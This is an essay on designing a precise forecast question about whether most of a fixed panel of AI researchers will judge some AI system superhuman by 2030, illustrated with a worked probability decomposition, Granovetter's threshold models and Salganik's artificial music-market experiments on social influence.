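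Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test named after Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a clairvoyant who could look into the future could say definitively whether the event happened. The loose question fails because a clairvoyant could see every website and poll of 2030 and still not know how to answer it.

Even words much less vague than "superintelligent" can make a forecast question hard to resolve. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly from a cultured animal product for less than $100. Near the deadline it was unclear what "regularly sells" meant or what counted as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to settle the matter.

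Here is a more precise question.

> **By the end of 2030, will more than half of a fixed panel of AI researchers say that an AI system exists which outperforms the best human experts in practically every cognitive field?** In January 2027 the organisers draw 400 members at random from people who published at six leading AI venues in 2026 and who agree to vote. They draw a reserve list in the same way, only to replace members who die or leave research. In November 2030 each member privately answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" to this question: "Does any AI system, released or not, do better work than the best human experts in at least 18 of the 20 fields listed below?" The list includes mathematics, law, medical diagnosis, fiction and negotiation. The experts work without AI, and the system works without expert guidance. Copies of a model that work together count as one system. Cost doesn't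 matter. The question resolves yes if at least 201 members answer "yes", and no otherwise. If the organisers can't hold the vote, a second institution, named when the question opens, holds it in December 2030. If neither does, the question is void. Three arbiters, also named at the start, decide anything these rules don't cover, guided by the question's purpose, which is to learn what members believe about AI's ability.

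### Why each condition is there

The panel consists of researchers because they follow the evidence more closely than most people. A panel of officials or members of the public would be just as legitimate, but the question would then be about a different group's perception. Because the membership is fixed in 2027, forecasters know who will vote, and nobody can choose members in 2030 based on the members' existing views. However, the panel leaves out everyone who enters the field after 2026, and its volunteers may differ from the researchers who decline to join.

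"More than half" is the ordinary meaning of "most", and LEAP's question about AGI uses the same share. But more than half of those who vote can be less than half of the panel. Suppose that 180 of the 400 members believe such a system exists, and that they are more likely to vote than the 220 who don't. If 162 believers and 143 others vote, 53% of the votes are "yes", although only 45% of the panel believes it. Requiring at least 201 "yes" votes prevents this mistake.

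The rule can also cause the opposite mistake. If 220 members believe such a system exists but only 80% of them vote, the count is 176 and the question resolves no. The organisers should therefore pay members to vote and remind those who are late. A Metaculus checklist includes checking whether the headline is stronger or weaker than the resolution criteria, which is another reason to count the whole panel. A headline about more than half of the panel would be too strong if half of the voters were enough.

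The ballot describes an ability instead of using the word "superintelligent" because the surveys of researchers and the public show how much wording can change answers. *Best practices for question writing* uses "AGI" as an example of an ambiguous term, and "superintelligence" has the same problem. The ballot also replaces "practically every" with a specific threshold, "at least 18 of the 20 fields". Another question writer might reasonably choose 19 or a different list, but forecasters would still know what the members had to judge.

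The ballot's phrase "do better work" refers to finished work, so a system gets no credit for raw ability that it can't yet use. In Raj (2026), *Superintelligence is arriving*, Alexandr Wang of Meta says that models no longer lack the intelligence to surpass humanity in every field. He thinks the remaining gaps are specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. A panel member who agreed with him could say either that a superintelligent mind already exists or that models don't yet outperform anyone in fields where they lack the know-how. Under the ballot's wording, that member should answer "no" until the gaps close. The rule against expert guidance also excludes cases like Alpöge's work with Claude, where the pair may have been better than either alone.

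The end of 2030 is soon enough for most of the panel to survive, and it falls within the period about which forecasters disagree. A single vote is better than annual votes because repeated voting makes it more likely that support will exceed 50% by chance. Suppose that support averages 48% but varies randomly between votes with a standard deviation of three points. Support then has about a one-in-four chance of exceeding 50% in any given vote. If the variations are independent, the chance that it does so in at least one of four annual votes is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. However, a single vote can't establish the perception date, and it would miss a majority that formed in 2028 and had dissolved by 2030.

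*Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* distinguishes writing a question's details in advance from stating general principles and a procedure for deciding details later. The fallback uses both methods. Written details make a forecast easier to score, but nobody can foresee every odd case, such as a company merging two systems during the week of the vote. The arbiters deal with such cases, and naming the arbiters at the start prevents an argument about who should decide.

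A question can be precise without measuring perception, as the markets on company announcements show. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* lists a market that covers every company and excludes announcements of "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" systems. Its prices implied a 73% chance of an announcement before 2031, the same deadline as the model question. A clairvoyant could easily settle this market, but would do so from press statements rather than public perception.

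### An answer from three probabilities

Like LEAP's question about AGI, this one combines a forecast of AI with a forecast of the panel, which may recognise a capable system or raise a false alarm. The probability of a yes is

P = P(capable) × P(majority agrees, given capable) + P(not capable) × P(majority agrees, given not capable)

"Capable" means that some system meets the description by the time of the vote. All the inputs below are invented to show the method, and readers should substitute their own.

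Suppose a forecaster gives a 35% chance that a system will be capable. She thinks there is a 60% chance that a majority will say so if one is, and a 5% chance that a majority will mistakenly say so if none is. Her forecast is 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.65 × 0.05 = 0.2425, or about 24%. The first term contributes 21 of those 24 percentage points.

A looser definition gives a very different answer. Suppose the ballot asked only whether a system does better work than a typical professional in most cognitive fields. The forecaster might give an 85% chance that a system will meet that description, and a 70% chance that a majority will recognise it if one does. With the same 5% chance of mistaken agreement, her answer is 0.85 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.6025, or about 60%.

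If the ballot used the word "superintelligent" without a description, she wouldn't know which definition the members had in mind. If they all use the same definition, and are equally likely to use either, her answer is the average of her probabilities for the two, about 42%. That figure doesn't describe either definition well, and much of its uncertainty is about what the word means rather than about AI.

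A worse problem would arise if panel members used different definitions. Any system that meets the strict definition also meets the loose one, so on the same invented figures there is a 50% chance (85% minus 35%) that only the loose one will be met. In that case, if half the members used each definition and everyone judged correctly, the vote would be 200 to 200, and the result could depend on how two or three members understood a word.

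To find which input affects the forecast most, the forecaster can vary the inputs one at a time, each over a range she considers plausible. The ranges here are invented too.

| Input | Starting value | Plausible range | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system is capable | 35% | 15% to 60% | 13% to 38% |
| A majority agrees, given capable | 60% | 30% to 85% | 14% to 33% |
| A majority agrees, given not capable | 5% | 1% to 15% | 22% to 31% |

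The chance that a system is capable matters most, because moving it across its plausible range changes the answer by about 25 points, compared with 19 for recognition and 9 for mistaken agreement. A wide range for capability seems realistic, since well-informed forecasters disagree by more than a decade about when such systems will arrive. For changes of equal size, though, the chance of mistaken agreement has the largest effect. Raising it by 10 points adds 6.5 points to the answer, compared with 5.5 for capability and 3.5 for recognition. It has the smallest effect in the table only because its plausible range is narrow, since a large mistaken majority seems unlikely. It deserves more attention from anyone who expects panelists to be easily impressed.

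Even a forecaster who was certain that a system would be capable by November 2030 would answer only 60% if she kept the 60% chance of recognition. To go higher, she would need a reason to think researchers were more likely to recognize the capability.

The 60% chance of recognition also depends on when the system appears. Suppose the 35% chance of capability consists of a 20% chance that the system appears by the end of 2028 and a 15% chance that it appears later. If an early system has an 80% chance of recognition and a late one has a one-in-three chance, the first term is 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.33 ≈ 0.21, the same as before. If 2028 ends without such a system, the forecaster should lower her estimate of recognition as well as her estimate of capability, because the panel will have less time to notice.

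### How one person can decide the outcome

Estimating the chance of recognition is especially hard because researchers influence each other. If each decided independently, a forecaster could survey a few hundred about what would convince them and add up the answers. But when researchers watch their colleagues, two groups that start with almost the same opinions can reach very different conclusions.

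*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains how this happens, using a riot as its main example. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot alone, while someone with a threshold of 50 waits until 50 others have joined.

Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which makes two, enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot would end with one participant.

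The rule is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of people who have joined by round t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. Joining stops when a round adds nobody. The table shows the result for Granovetter's two crowds and a third in which one of the people with a threshold of 2 becomes willing to act alone.

| Thresholds in the crowd | Average threshold | People who join |
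|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 … 99 | 49.50 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 … 99 | 49.51 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 2, 3, 4 … 99 | 49.49 | 100 |

The averages are almost identical, so a poll that measured only the average would not show the difference between the crowds. Granovetter imagines that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker. He warns against inferring what individuals want from what the group does.

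The same arithmetic applies if "joining" means saying that AI is superintelligent. A researcher with a threshold of 0 says so on the evidence alone, while one with a threshold of 60 waits until 60 colleagues have said it. In the second crowd, a poll would find 1% agreement. If a new result then convinced one more person outright, as in the third crowd, agreement would eventually reach 100%, and a forecaster who saw the 1% would have had little reason to expect that rise.

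These thresholds are artificially regular, but Granovetter found a similar jump with normally distributed thresholds. He kept the average threshold at 25 in a crowd of 100 and increased the standard deviation. The final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2. A forecaster would need to know the spread of researchers' thresholds very precisely to predict which side of such a jump the researchers were on.

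Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that this unpredictability depends partly on Granovetter's unrealistic assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. Real people sometimes act a little early or late, so Macy and Evtushenko gave each person a probability of joining that rises smoothly as the crowd approaches that person's threshold. In their main version, someone whose threshold is 10 points above the current level still has about a 12% chance of joining.

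In groups of 100 at Granovetter's critical point with exact thresholds, almost everyone ended up taking part in a quarter of the groups, while participation failed to spread in the rest. With a small amount of randomness, every group reached nearly full participation within about 25 rounds, because a few impulsive people filled the gaps between thresholds. Groups of ten remained very unpredictable, which is another reason to prefer a large panel to a verdict by three or four experts. When people were less interested in joining, however, randomness made the outcome harder to predict because participation spread unexpectedly in some groups.

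Their model also doesn't specify how long a round lasts. Twenty-five rounds would take 25 years if researchers learned their colleagues' opinions only from an annual survey, but about six months if they learned them from weekly online discussion. A forecaster could therefore be right that agreement will come but wrong about whether it comes by 2030.

### Eight versions of the same music market

Nobody can rerun history to see whether a different group of early believers would have led the same researchers to a different opinion. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got round this problem for pop music by creating several histories at once.

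Researchers recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants who chose to listen to a song had to rate it from one to five stars while it played, and could then download it. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs, or to a group that also saw how many times previous participants had downloaded each song.

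The researchers divided the second group at random into eight "worlds". In each world, every song began with no downloads, and participants saw only that world's download counts. The worlds had the same songs and similar people, so large differences between their charts had to come from chance and from people following each other.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and in the second they were in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much more noticeable. To measure unpredictability, they compared a song's share of all downloads in each pair of worlds and averaged the differences. If a song had 2% of downloads in one world, 5% in another and 11% in a third, the differences would be 3, 9 and 6 points, an average of 6.

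In both versions, the worlds with visible download counts differed from each other more than random halves of the independent group did, and the gap was larger in the second version. Visible counts also made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular in all eight worlds. The best songs, as measured by success in the independent group, rarely did very badly, and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

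Salganik and colleagues also point out that social influence makes people appear to agree more within each world, so success looks predictable afterwards. The same could happen with opinion about AI. If 80% of researchers called a system superintelligent, observers would probably say the evidence had made this inevitable, even though only 40% might have done so on the same evidence if different people had spoken first.

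Even false information about popularity can have a lasting effect. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' displayed popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. A widely reported but mistaken claim that most experts already consider AI superintelligent might similarly persuade some experts to agree. A public forecast giving a 90% chance of majority agreement might also influence panelists who read it. Metaculus tries to avoid questions whose forecasts could harmfully influence the outcome.

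### Where researchers differ from rioters and listeners

Unlike liking a song, which is a matter of taste, the ballot question has a true or false answer. Researchers can run a model, read its proofs and compare its work with that of experts. Their private ballot also removes some of the pressure in Granovetter's riot, where joining is safer after many others have joined because the police are less likely to catch any one person. A panel member who votes "yes" in secret risks nothing if everyone else votes "no".

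Strong enough evidence could bring agreement with very little imitation. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a day after Alpöge announced it, while other mathematicians were still examining it. They relied on independent checking programs rather than waiting for a certain number of colleagues to agree. If an AI system kept winning blind comparisons against the best novelists, negotiators, lawyers and doctors, 201 panelists might answer "yes" without knowing what anyone else thought. In Granovetter's terms, the evidence would reduce most of their thresholds to 0, and the order in which they answered would hardly matter.

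The threshold model is more useful if the evidence is uneven, with clear AI victories in mathematics and programming but only disputed tests in law and fiction. No member can judge all 20 fields alone. A specialist in computer vision has good reason to trust colleagues who have studied AI's legal work, but if those colleagues are wrong, everyone who relies on them will be wrong too.

Researchers could measure how much this matters by copying the design of the music experiment. They could put the ballot question to several thousand AI researchers outside the panel, divided at random into nine groups. People in eight of the groups would see a running count of their own group's votes, and people in the ninth would see no count. If agreement ended up between 45% and 50% in every group, imitation would have little effect, and forecasters could concentrate on the evidence about AI. If it ranged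 from 20% to 80%, even a forecaster who knew exactly what AI could do in 2030 should stay unsure how the panel would vote.
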